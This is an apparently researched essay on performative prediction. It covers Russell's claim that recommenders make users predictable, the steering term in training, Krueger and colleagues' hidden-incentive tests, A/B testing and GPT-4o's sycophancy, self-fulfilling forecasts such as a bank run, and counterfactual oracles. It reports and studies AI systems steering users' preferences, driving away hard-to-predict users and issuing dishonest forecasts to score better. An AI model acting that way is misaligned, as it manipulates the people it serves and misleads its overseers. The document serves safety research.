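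The calculation is also difficult. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't show how the system's actions would have affected the reward if people's preferences had developed differently. The developer needs a simulation of users or further assumptions about them, and a simulation can have errors like those in the recommender audit. Even with a perfect simulation, the objective doesn't rule out all unwanted influence. Carroll and colleagues compare it to the natural shifts reward, under which the assistant still pushes Derek into poetry.

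### Governing how preferences change

If a system will change people whatever its incentives, a developer might try to decide which changes are acceptable. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose treating this as a control problem of regulating how a person's preferences develop over time. They separate preferences into layers: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values. A recommendation could satisfy immediate wants while working against lasting values. They want changes in preferences to be coherent and grounded in evidence, to leave people more capable, and to be ones people approve of on reflection. They also call for limits on manipulation.

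This allows for welcome influence. Kanwal and Tran point out that societies already shape preferences on purpose, as when schools teach tolerance or health services help people stop smoking. A good argument would pass their test because it changes people by giving them better reasons, while a conspiracy feed would fail because its claims are false, even if Bob's scores matched those of someone who had learned something true.

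Approval on reflection is harder to use as a test. Once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he may reflect on the change and approve of it, so a developer still has to decide which Bob to ask, and when. The way he is asked may also affect his answer. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people's stated preferences depended on the wording and order of the questions, and on whether they had to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. If an AI system asks the questions, it could influence the answers that the developer is using to check its influence.

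## Why accuracy rewards making people predictable, and which learners act on it

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that social media algorithms that maximise clicks change users' preferences, as well as learning them, to make users more predictable, because a platform can reliably offer a predictable person something to click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, and he lists a resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

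Four things have to be true for the whole claim to hold:

1. A system scores better when its users are easier to predict.
2. What the system shows people can make them easier to predict.
3. Training leads the system to do this because it improves the score. Russell writes that the algorithm learns to change its environment "like any rational entity".
4. Real platforms have done it, on a scale that matters for politics.

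The accuracy gained by making people more predictable follows from the mathematics of log loss. Whether a system acts on this incentive depends on how developers train it, and the most common method does not reward doing so. Determining how far real platforms have changed people requires field evidence.

### The gain from predictability

Expected log loss equals the conditional entropy, H(Y | X), plus the predictor's own error. Suppose a viewer choosing between a sports video and a news video picks sports 95% of the time. A forecast of 95% has an average loss of 0.286 bits, the lowest possible. A forecast of 80% has an average loss of 0.422 bits, of which 0.286 bits are the same entropy and 0.136 bits are error, the only part that training can remove.

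Now take a predictor that has no error left. Half its users are waverers, who choose each video half the time, and half are regulars, who choose sport 95% of the time. The predictor can tell them apart, so its average loss is 1 bit for a waverer and 0.286 bits for a regular. If the mix of users changes, the score changes too:

| Waverers / regulars | Average log loss | Top guess is right |
|---|---|---|
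| 50 / 50 | 0.643 bits | 72.5% |
| 10 / 90 | 0.358 bits | 90.5% |

The loss falls by 44% although the predictor has learned nothing. This drop is also large compared with what learning could achieve. A predictor fitted to the average habits of this half-and-half population, but unable to tell the two types apart, would have a loss of 0.849 bits. Learning to distinguish them perfectly would reduce the loss by about 0.2 bits, and changing the mix reduces it by nearly 0.3 more.

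The first row could change into the second in two ways. Out of 100 users, 40 waverers could take up the regulars' habits, or about 44 waverers could leave the platform. Krueger and colleagues call a change in people's choices concept shift and a change in who uses the system covariate shift. Average log loss is the same either way, because it is calculated only over the users who remain.

A company can also lower the entropy by collecting more information, without changing anyone. If waverers always choose sport on days when their team has played, access to the fixture list would make them easier to predict. Falling loss on a live platform therefore does not by itself show that people have changed.

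Russell's argument is about clicks, and predictable people don't always click often. Someone who ignores 99% of what a platform shows is very easy to predict, with an entropy of 0.08 bits, but adds almost nothing to a score based on clicks. Predictability and clicks rise together when the platform has something that predictable people reliably choose. If it shows each visitor only the likelier video, and visitors click only when they would have chosen that video, clicks per 100 visits rise from 72.5 to 90.5 in the example.

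The formula does not favour extreme views either, because a person who always picks the middle option is as easy to predict as one who always picks the most partisan. Any push towards extremes has to come from the people themselves and the material on offer.

### The term that retraining leaves out

Suppose a developer could calculate how a small change to the model would affect its loss after release. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, write this slope, or gradient, as a sum of two terms. In the notation used earlier, where D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from releasing a model with parameters θ, it is

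∇ loss after release = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇ log p(z; θ)]

Here *z* is a recorded case drawn from D(θ), ℓ is the loss on that case, p(z; θ) is the probability that releasing the model leads to that record, and ∇ is the slope with respect to the model's parameters. The learning term, on the left of the plus sign, measures how the loss on today's cases would change if the forecasts changed. The steering term, on the right, measures how the cases themselves would change, and it favours any adjustment that makes high-loss cases rarer.

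The learning term is zero for the perfect predictor of waverers and regulars, because no other forecast would do better on today's users. The steering term can still be nonzero, because each percentage point of users who change from waverers to regulars lowers the average loss by 0.00714 bits. Any adjustment to the model that caused this change would therefore improve the score.

Ordinary training calculates only the learning term. It adjusts the model to fit a file of recorded cases, and the file stays the same whatever the new parameters are. The file doesn't show what people would have done if the developer had released a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the general point that a developer can't tell from such data how any other model would perform once released. *Performative Power* (2022) calls this kind of training ex-ante optimisation.

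If repeating this kind of training settles on a model, that model is what *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes as performatively stable: no other model has a lower loss on the data that result from releasing it. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data from its own release. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data never contradict the model, even when a different model would have scored better on the data from its own release. The perfect predictor is stable with a half-and-half population, but it isn't optimal if releasing some other model would have moved the mix to 10/90 with only a small drop in accuracy.

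They also present a theorem on when retraining settles. If the data respond only weakly to the model, each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by

εβ/γ

where ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, β how strongly the slope of the loss depends on the data, and γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. When this ratio is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable point. At a ratio of one half, five rounds remove 97% of the distance.

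An example from Izzo and colleagues shows how much the missing term can matter. The model is a single number θ between −1 and 1, each record *z* comes from a bell curve whose average depends on θ, and the loss is θ × z. (This artificial loss can be negative, unlike log loss.) If the average of *z* is 2θ + 1, then

loss after release = θ(2θ + 1) = 2θ² + θ

learning term = 2θ + 1

steering term = 2θ

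| Method | Where θ ends up | Loss after release |
|---|---|---|
| Small steps using both terms | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| Small steps using the learning term | −0.5 | 0 |
| Full retraining in every round | Alternates between −1 and 1 | Alternates between 1 and 3 |

Full retraining never settles, because each model is the best fit to the current data, and releasing it reverses that data. The convergence theorem doesn't apply because the loss is linear in θ for any fixed data set, so it has no curvature.

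To include the steering term, Izzo and colleagues compare past releases of the model. Their method uses how the data changed after each change in the parameters to estimate how it would respond to another, then adds the result to the learning term. The developer must know the general form of the data distribution and use at least as many past releases as the model has parameters. This version of the method is therefore feasible for a model with a few parameters but not for a neural network with billions.

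Researchers disagree about whether leaving out the steering term is a fault. Izzo and colleagues think the main purpose of training is to reach the lowest loss after release, so they consider methods that stop at a stable point inadequate. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) also develop ways to minimise that loss directly, and they warn that stable models can be far from optimal. Krueger and colleagues would call the same improvement cheating if it came from changing a news site's readers, because the system would have changed the task instead of solving it. Their objection applies when the developer wanted to forecast people as they were, but a bank that wants fewer defaults may welcome steering.

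Russell's comparison with a rational entity therefore fails for standard training on a fixed data set, which includes the basic training of language models and the periodic refitting of recommenders to their click records. A model trained this way may still make people more predictable by accident, as the assistant in the sign-off example did, but the training doesn't favour it for that. Reinforcement learning over a long horizon is different because it scores actions by their consequences. Between these two cases are systems that developers intend to be short-sighted, but whose training includes a further step that restores the steering term.

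### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues studied that possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. An early version by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, appeared at a 2019 workshop. The full paper dates from September 2020, and they have posted no revision since.

In their terms, an incentive is present if acting on it would improve the system's score, revealed if it isn't hidden from the learner, and pursued if the learner acts on it.

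A recommender that would score higher if hard-to-predict users left has an incentive to drive them away. The incentive stays hidden if training scores each prediction separately and ignores who visits later. It may be revealed when another part of the training process compares recommenders after their users have changed. Even then the recommender may not pursue it, perhaps because working out which articles drive people away is too difficult, or because improving its predictions raises its score more. A sceptic about Russell's claim could accept that the incentive exists and can be revealed but doubt that recommenders pursue it, on the grounds that any gain from changing people would be outweighed by the larger gains from matching what they already like.

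Developers commonly hide incentives from learners. Any model would score better on a test if it had memorised the answers, so developers keep the test set out of training. The incentive remains, but the model can't act on it. Krueger and colleagues worry that developers also unknowingly hide the incentive to change users, for instance by training offline, and may then reveal it with a change that looks harmless.

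They don't treat every change that a system causes in its data as bad. A collision warning, for example, is meant to make its own forecast false by getting the driver to brake. They also don't want systems that work to keep people's preferences fixed, because good arguments and evidence change preferences too. They want a system with no incentive either to change people's preferences or to keep them the same.

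### Two unit tests

If a learner doesn't pursue an incentive, the incentive may be hidden or the learner may be too weak. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two environments so simple that any learner would be expected to pursue a revealed incentive. They call these unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on single pieces of code.

In the prediction test, the learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. On any single step, the best guess for both is zero. But whenever its guess for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes the variance of the first number from the expected loss on the next step. If that variance is greater than 0.25, the learner can lower its long-run loss by making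 a worse prediction now to make the next number predictable, and it fails the test if it does this.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more on the current step, but a learner that always defects averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Training counted only the current reward, so the learner should defect. Cooperation is a failure here because the learner gives up reward now to improve its own later situation, as a recommender would if it gave up clicks today to have more predictable users next month.

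Ordinary learners, trained step by step on the current loss or reward, almost never failed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way to tune a model's settings automatically. It trains several learners side by side in an inner loop. After a fixed number of steps, an outer loop does three things:

1. It scores every learner.
2. It replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth.
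3. It makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step of training moves the model.

The outer loop copies what a learner has learned as well as its settings, so it can spread a behaviour directly. With the outer loop added and a large population, learners often failed both tests, even though the environment, the loss and the inner loop's short horizon were unchanged. Failures became more common with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusual learner, and with shorter intervals between rounds of selection, which give the outer loop more chances to copy that learner.

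### How selection brings the future back in

One explanation is that the outer loop spans more time than the inner loop. A learner that performs worse for a few steps in order to do better later can already be doing better when the outer loop scores it. But population-based training scored learners only on their latest step, and they failed even when selection happened after every step.

The other explanation is that a learner's current move is correlated with its previous one. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the previous step, so it is probably in the bottom row of the table, earning 0. A habitual defector is probably in the top row, earning −0.5. Habitual cooperators therefore tend to score higher on any single step, even though cooperating always lowers that step's score by half a point.

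Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 0.5, so the outer loop replaces another learner with a copy of it. On the next step the copy also earns 0.5, but the original defector earns −0.5 because its previous move was to defect. By the reward table, both then do worse than the remaining cooperators. The cooperators can start to replace them, so defection spreads only briefly.

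The team ran two controls to test the explanations separately. In one, the outer loop used reinforcement learning to increase the total reward over each interval. Learners then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step, so a longer interval can reveal the incentive even without population-based training.

The other control used Q-learning with no outer loop. This form of Q-learning keeps an average of the reward that has followed each action and usually chooses the action with the higher average. The horizon was again a single step, and the learner acted at random 10% of the time. If its previous moves were split evenly between cooperating and defecting, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, and it would learn to defect. But it tends to repeat its previous move, so most of its experience of defecting comes from the top row and most of its experience of cooperating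 from the bottom row. The two averages can then stay nearly equal.

In three of five runs, the Q-learner cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. The appendix reports a larger set of 30 runs, including those five, in which the Q-learner learned to cooperate most of the time in only ten and to defect in the rest. Cooperation showed no sign of dying out in longer runs of 50,000 steps.

Krueger and colleagues also started all of these runs artificially, by giving the learner one invented memory of defecting after a defection, with its reward of −0.5, and setting its previous move to cooperation. Without such a start, it always learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that ignoring future reward does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it gives little reason to expect Q-learning to fail often.

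### Moving learners between environments

The proposed remedy is context swapping, which runs several copies of the environment with one learner in each and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. A learner that cooperates then improves the situation for the next learner to arrive. Under population-based training, this puts the cooperator at a disadvantage, because the outer loop compares learners with one another and the cooperator has raised a rival's score.

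Context swapping reduced cooperation and deliberately bad guesses nearly to the level of ordinary learners. But with only ten learners and selection after every step, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Among the Q-learners, context swapping prevented majority cooperation in every run.

### A simulated news site

The unit tests leave out everything that makes people hard to change, so the team also built the simulation that Farquhar and colleagues later used to test path-specific objectives, a news site with several types of reader and article. Each step runs as follows:

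1. A reader arrives. Types with greater loyalty to the site arrive more often.
2. The recommender predicts which type of article the reader will choose and puts one type at the top.
3. The reader chooses an article according to their type's interests.
4. That type's loyalty changes in line with its interest in the top article.
5. That type's interest in the topic of the top article increases, whether or not the reader chose it.

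The recommender was a small neural network trained by ordinary supervised learning to predict the reader's choice. The team ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, each with 20 learners. In population-based training, an outer loop selected learners for accuracy every ten steps.

The simulation's rules made readers change in both conditions, and after a few hundred steps a single type usually made up almost the whole audience. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but the audience and its interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Faster learning might explain some of this, so Krueger and colleagues compared the two conditions at equal accuracy. Below about 60% accuracy, readers changed less with population-based training than with ordinary training, but above that they changed more. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly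 strong predictors can exploit the incentive.

If that is right, a test on a weak model could miss a problem that appears as the model improves. But the evidence is indirect. Accuracy in this simulation also rises because the audience becomes more uniform, so the 60% figure doesn't measure skill alone, and the threshold may not apply to other systems. The general pattern also depended on starting with roughly equal numbers of each type and on loyalty changing faster than interests.

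Context swapping had no significant effect here on how much readers changed under population-based training, and without that training it hampered learning. Krueger and colleagues explain that the copies of the site develop different audiences, so the best predictions for one copy are wrong for the next. This problem doesn't arise in the unit tests, because the right answer is the same in every copy.

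### Choosing between versions on live users

Many parts of population-based training are familiar to companies that release software, though few would call their release process that. In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of a system to randomly chosen groups of users, compares the results and keeps the version that did better. Further work starts from that version's parameters. Even if each version came from ordinary training, which has no steering term, the choice between them depends on what happened after release.

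Suppose the company tests two versions on waverers and regulars. The accurate version has no error of its own and leaves people as they are. The steering version has an error of 0.05 bits, but over a month it turns a fifth of its waverers into regulars. Suppose also that if users switch between versions every day, half as many waverers become regulars, and both versions serve the resulting mix.

| How the company compares them | Accurate version | Steering version |
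|---|---|---|
| On the first day, or on old records | 0.643 bits | 0.693 bits |
| After a month, with each user kept on one version | 0.643 bits | 0.622 bits |
| After a month, with users reassigned every day | 0.608 bits | 0.658 bits |

The steering version wins only in the middle row, where the company waits long enough for people to change and credits the change to the version that caused it. It can win without anyone at the company knowing why. Reassigning users works like context swapping, but it avoids the separate audiences that made context swapping fail on the simulated news site, because the same people move between the versions.

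A different check, keeping departed users in the count, can show when a predictor has raised its accuracy by driving people away. Suppose 44 of the 50 waverers in a group of 100 leave. Accuracy among those who remain rises from 72.5% to about 90%, but correct predictions per 100 original users fall from 72.5 to 50.5. The check doesn't help if the waverers stay and change their habits.

OpenAI decided to release its GPT-4o update partly because of live test results. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, favourable user evaluations from A/B tests persuaded the company. OpenAI had told its own testers to concentrate on tone and style, without asking them to look for sycophancy. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that the company later called its reliance on the positive test results a mistake. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*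 (2025) lists behaviours beyond flattery that passed the tests, including validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

The episode resembles one round of the outer loop, in which a version did well with users and the company selected it. But the tests measured approval, and users may have approved because the model suited tastes they already had, so the episode isn't evidence that selection favoured making people predictable. To detect steering, OpenAI would have needed to test whether the new version's advantage grew as people used it, and whether those people then responded differently to the old version.

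A company that compares two versions a month applies much weaker selection than an outer loop that chooses among 1,000 learners after every step. A company that runs many tests at once and builds each new version from the last winner comes closer to the outer loop. The learners in the unit tests were tiny, with a single adjustable number in the prisoner's dilemma, so their failure rates can't be applied to commercial systems.

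Reassigning users also has a drawback, because a company that never leaves anyone on one version for long can't detect slow harm, such as the disillusionment that clickbait causes. The company could run tests with and without reassignment and compare the results. If a version performs better only when users stay with it, the company would have to find out whether they came to value it over time or became easier to predict.

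## Predictors that take their own influence into account

The predictors discussed so far could make people more predictable without modelling how people react to them. A more capable predictor might anticipate those reactions, as a central bank does when it considers how markets will respond to its forecast. The predictor's announcement then affects its loss both through the accuracy of the forecast and through what people do after hearing it.

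### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose an events app tells everyone invited to a party what share of the guests will come. People prefer full parties, so a high forecast attracts more of them. If the app announces 95%, then 95% come. If it announces 5%, then 5% come. An announcement of 50% also comes true, because it leaves exactly half the guests willing to go. Each of these forecasts is a fixed point, a forecast that comes true once people have heard it and acted on it. If f(q) is the share who come after an announcement of q, a fixed point satisfies

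f(q) = q

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) uses fixed points as its standard of honesty, because a fixed point is a forecast that matches what the forecaster expects to happen after making it. At least one fixed point exists whenever the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. There is only one if any change in the forecast changes the outcome by a smaller amount.

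Even a forecast that undermines itself, which LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* calls a self-refuting prophecy, can have a fixed point, a value that comes true when announced. If announcing that a share q of drivers will use a bridge causes a share 0.8 − 0.5q to use it, the fixed point is about 53%.

A fixed point has no forecasting error, so its expected log loss is the entropy of the outcome. For the party, that is 0.286 bits per guest at 5% or 95%, and 1 bit at 50%. An app that chose among the three by expected log loss would pick either 5% or 95%, with no preference between the empty party and the full one. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an earlier post that Treutlein and Hudson worked on, proves that when there are two outcomes, the fixed point further from 50% scores better under any proper scoring rule that treats the outcomes alike.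 Rules that treat them differently can favour one outcome.

Oesterheld and colleagues give a more worrying example, in which a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so an announced probability of q makes the true probability

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

This formula has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected log loss, 0.469 bits, although the bank will probably survive after the first and fail after the second. Neither forecast minimizes the loss. Announcing 97% makes a run 94% likely and has an expected loss of 0.364 bits, while the best forecast that leaves the bank likely to survive has an expected loss of 0.435 bits. An AI that chose its announcement to minimize expected log loss would therefore help cause the run and overstate its probability.

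### Why the best-scoring forecast can be false

Log loss normally rewards honest forecasts. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 40% chance gets the lowest expected loss by saying 40%. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that this guarantee depends on an assumption McCarthy stated in 1956, that the forecaster can't influence the event.

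Suppose a college announces what share of students will drop a course, and students are more likely to drop it if they expect others to. An announcement of q makes the true share 0.2 + 0.5q. The only fixed point is 40%, but lower announcements have a lower loss:

| Announced | Share who drop the course | Entropy | Forecasting error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 0.971 bits | 0 | 0.971 bits |
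| 30% | 35% | 0.934 bits | 0.008 bits | 0.942 bits |
| 18% | 29% | 0.869 bits | 0.052 bits | 0.921 bits |
| 10% | 25% | 0.811 bits | 0.133 bits | 0.944 bits |

The best-scoring announcement is about 18%, which is wrong by 11 percentage points. By luck, it also reduces the number of students who drop out, which may please the college. If the true share were instead 0.3 + 0.5q, the honest forecast would be 60% and the best-scoring one 82%, and announcing 82% would raise the dropout rate to 71%.

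Small departures from honesty are nearly free. Announcing 39% instead of 40% lowers the entropy by about 0.003 bits and adds an error of less than 0.0001 bits. The error grows with the square of the departure, while the gain grows in proportion to it, so a little dishonesty pays at almost any fixed point. For log loss, the departure stops paying where

true share − announced share = slope × q(1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/q)

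The slope is the change in the outcome divided by the change in the forecast, and is 0.5 for the college. The right-hand side is zero only if the forecast has no influence or q is one half. Its largest value is about 0.22 times the slope. The earlier post likewise puts the error at roughly a fifth of the slope, so a forecast with a slope of 0.25 can be off by up to 5 percentage points.

The post also compares the forecaster to a trader who owns shares that pay out if a candidate wins an election. She may buy more at a small loss if the purchase makes the candidate more likely to win, because the shares she already owns then gain value. The price she is willing to pay therefore no longer shows how likely she thinks the candidate is to win.

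Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule. For any such rule and any fixed point between 0 and 1, there are situations where no other fixed point exists and a false forecast still scores better. If people's reactions are drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best forecast is almost never a fixed point. The team also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes and a quadratic score. The straight-line distance between the list of announced probabilities and the list of true ones averaged 0.10.

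These results describe a forecaster that has an exact model of how people will react and announces whichever forecast minimises its expected loss. They don't show that training produces such a forecaster.

### Changing the score

With two outcomes, a developer can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as desired by making the score steeper in some places than in others, but getting very close requires a very uneven score. To keep the college's forecast within one percentage point of the truth, the rule that Oesterheld and colleagues construct has to penalise a small mistake near 67% about 65 times as heavily as the same mistake near 50%, so a model trained on it might forecast badly near 50%. They prove that any rule with this guarantee has the same drawback, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

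With three or more outcomes, every proper scoring rule leaves some error, and for weak influence that error is at least proportional to the strength of the influence. Even with two outcomes, a forecaster facing several fixed points has a reason to pick the highest or the lowest. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate a yes-or-no outcome, but Oesterheld and colleagues point out that his analysis covers only particular kinds of reaction to the prediction.

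A different approach scores forecasters against one another. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, considers experts who tell a decision-maker what would happen under each available action. An expert who wants to be accurate has a reason to steer the decision towards the most predictable action. Hudson makes the competition zero-sum, so that one expert's gain is another's loss. Under log loss, the reason this works is visible in the entropy identity:

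(entropy + A's error) − (entropy + B's error) = A's error − B's error

An easy question helps both experts equally, so neither gains by steering towards it. In a toy environment, training on the zero-sum score improved accuracy and could eliminate manipulation that the experts had already learned. The method addresses influence through a decision-maker's choice of action, and a forecast like the college's, which thousands of people read and react to separately, is harder to handle.

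### What past data teach a predictor

Developers train most predictors on records that already exist. Hubinger and colleagues point out that such a model's own forecasts never influenced its training data, so training doesn't reward it for taking its influence into account. But the data also contain no case in which its forecast should have changed the outcome and didn't, so training doesn't penalise it for doing so either. How the model behaves once people act on its forecasts therefore depends on how it generalises. The data do contain examples of people and earlier models allowing for the effect of their own predictions when writing about the future.

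Hubinger and colleagues describe several ways a model might handle its own influence on what it predicts. It might cut the reasoning short, for example by following the chain of predictions about predictions for only a few steps. That isn't necessarily dangerous, but nobody knows what assumptions it would use at the point where it stops. It might also search for a fixed point, or for a forecast that shifts the outcome towards something easier to predict. Their example is a model trained on old share prices and news. If its users trade on its forecasts, a forecast of a decline could cause a sell-off and so come true.

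People don't always refuse to bring about a bad forecast. In the share example, anyone who hears that the price will fall is better off selling, even though all the shareholders would be better off if nobody sold. When people can refuse, the forecasts that come true are those that look good to them, but Hubinger and colleagues doubt that people can judge complicated descriptions of the distant future well.

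With a feedback loop, unlike a single round of training, the training data can show earlier forecasts together with the outcomes that followed. Hubinger and colleagues mention in a footnote that a close predecessor of the model may have influenced the data. Suppose the college's earlier models announced dropout rates of 30% and 50%, and 35% and 45% of students then dropped the course. Those two points are enough to recover the line 0.2 + 0.5q, where q is the announced rate. A new model could learn from them how students respond to announcements in general.

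However, training on those records does not reward the model for announcing 18%, because its loss on an old record depends only on how well it predicts that record's outcome, given what an earlier model announced. The loop can therefore teach the model how announcements affect outcomes, which a manipulative forecaster would need to know, without giving it an incentive to manipulate them. The model can learn this only if the records include the announcements, since a file of outcomes alone would show dropout rates of 35% and 45% without showing why they differed.

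### The Predict-O-Matic debate

In October 2019 Abram Demski published *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story about a powerful prediction machine, and researchers debated whether training a system purely to predict would lead it to make self-fulfilling forecasts. Those who thought it would reasoned that a capable predictor will learn that people read its forecasts, so to be accurate it has to announce a fixed point, a forecast that is still accurate after people react to it. Where several fixed points exist, they argued, training will favour the one with the lowest loss.

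John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, disputes the first two steps. By "dualist" he means that a learning algorithm treats data about itself like any other data. Its model of the world may include a machine that makes accurate forecasts, but it has no special awareness that it *is* that machine. To predict the machine's next forecast in detail, it would have to simulate a machine that was simulating a machine, and so on, so in practice it would probably use a rough description instead.

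He also argues that a predictor can't use its forecast as an input while it is still working that forecast out, so it can't check how people would react to it. He imagines a share analyst who thinks a company is overvalued, then realises that publishing this opinion would bring the price down and make it false. She drops the column and looks for one that would still be true after publication. That search is an extra step that ordinary prediction doesn't include.

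Evan Hubinger replied in the comments that training favours simple models, so a predictor would probably use one copy of its decision process both to make forecasts and to describe the forecasting machine, and would in effect recognise itself. Storing a separate copy for each purpose would, he argued, be needlessly complicated. John_Maxwell answered that treating two similar staplers alike doesn't require believing that they are the same stapler. Current models can often identify text from their own developer's models, which makes complete ignorance of themselves less plausible than it was in 2019. But recognising a finished text is easier for a model than anticipating a forecast it hasn't yet made.

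Demski pointed out that a predictor may settle on self-fulfilling forecasts without searching for them. He described a person who often asks the predictor what they will do and tends to follow the answer. The forecasts make the person's behaviour more regular, the predictor learns the regularities, and its next forecasts reinforce them.

Vanessa Kosoy gave a simple model of this kind of drift. A happens 99% of the time when the machine outputs "A", and B always happens when it outputs "B". The machine assumes that its outputs have no effect, and chooses between "A" and "B" at random in the proportions it has observed. If it refits to the latest data in each round, A's share falls to 99% of its previous value each time. Starting from an even split, the share is 18% after 100 rounds and below 1% after 400.

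The machine ends up with a perfectly predictable outcome because learning from outcomes reinforces forecasts that make themselves come true, and these needn't be the ones with the lowest loss. Suppose that the forecast "A" comes true 90% of the time and "B" 80%. The same learner then settles at two thirds A and one third B, with an entropy of 0.918 bits, even though forecasting "A" every time would reduce the entropy to 0.469 bits. The third step of the original argument therefore fails for this kind of training.

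Lukas Finnveden traced his disagreement with John_Maxwell to different assumptions about training. He agreed that a predictor trained on a fixed set of records would probably end up dualist. But if developers had it forecast the real future and scored it on what happened, he argued, they would favour versions that found fixed points. John_Maxwell thought this sounded more like reinforcement learning. Finnveden replied that the developers might not notice the difference, since they would still be scoring forecasts against outcomes.

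Treutlein and Hudson make the distinction precise in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, and it depends on more than whether training is online. An online learner can adjust its forecast towards the latest outcome while treating that outcome as given. This update omits the steering term, so the learner can converge only to a fixed point. A college that announced 20% would observe 30%, announce that and observe 35%, then announce 35% and observe 37.5%, halving its distance from the fixed point of 40% each time.

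A learner can also try many announcements and keep the one with the lowest average loss, which here would be 18%. Treutlein and Hudson show that Q-learning and policy gradients, a standard reinforcement learning method, both optimize for this second result, as would an outer search that selects among learning algorithms by their total score. The students, the loss function and the records can be identical in both cases.

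The learner that treats outcomes as given is honest but can still cause harm. When there are several fixed points, its starting point determines which one it reaches. In the bank example, a forecaster that starts slightly below 60% moves to 10%, and one that starts slightly above moves to 90%. Treutlein and Hudson consider this learner safer because a better score isn't what leads it to the bank run, but customers still lose their savings if the run happens. They conclude that forecasts are safest when the predictor can't influence the outcome at all.

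The basic training of language models is the honest kind. But both sides in the debate argued from thought experiments, so experiments are still needed to show how a large model behaves once people act on its forecasts.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody saw

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose to remove the incentive by scoring only forecasts that nobody reads. They call the design a counterfactual oracle, where an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. It works as follows:

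1. The oracle makes a forecast.
2. A random draw decides, with a small probability, to hide the forecast from everyone. They call this an erasure.
3. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the forecast.
4. Otherwise the oracle gets a score of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the forecast.

If *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward is

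*I* × score(forecast, outcome)

A counterfactual oracle's forecast can't affect the outcome in the cases that are scored, so its best strategy is to forecast what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. Suppose 30% of students drop the course when the college announces nothing. The oracle would forecast 30%. Announcing that forecast would raise the share to 35%, but this wouldn't improve the oracle's score.

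Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When the forecast was hidden, each company made a fixed profit. When investors and customers saw it, the profit was 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. For a company that would have made 6 with the forecast hidden, the network published a forecast of 6 and the company made 7.8. A self-consistent forecast would have been 10.5. The design sacrifices the accuracy of published forecasts to remove the predictor's incentive to manipulate the people who read them.

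People often want a warning to describe what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that a forecast of a future risk should ideally prove false because people act on it. An oracle that forecast only what would still happen after its warning might omit a danger that a warning could prevent. The paper also proposes a variant in which forecasts are erased only in the world model that the system uses for planning, so nobody has to hide real forecasts.

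Armstrong and O'Rourke require that the automatic system be able to score the answer, so asking whether a treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment even when the answer is hidden. They also require that people not ask another oracle the same question after an erasure. Otherwise, the original oracle might forecast a world in which people had read the other oracle's answer, and the influence would return.

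The discussion *Problems with counterfactual oracles* raises several practical objections. A developer who hides 1% of forecasts needs 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 scored cases. Giving every other forecast a score of zero could also teach the oracle the wrong lesson, though the developer could skip training on those cases. One reply is to train the oracle on old data and use the hidden cases to keep it up to date. The developer draws the forecasts to hide at random after the oracle has made them, so the oracle can't tell which cases will count, and the hidden ones are a fair sample of the questions it faces.

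A harder objection to answer is that the design assumes the oracle is myopic. An oracle that also valued future scores could use its published answers to make later questions easier, as a recommender with a long horizon could.

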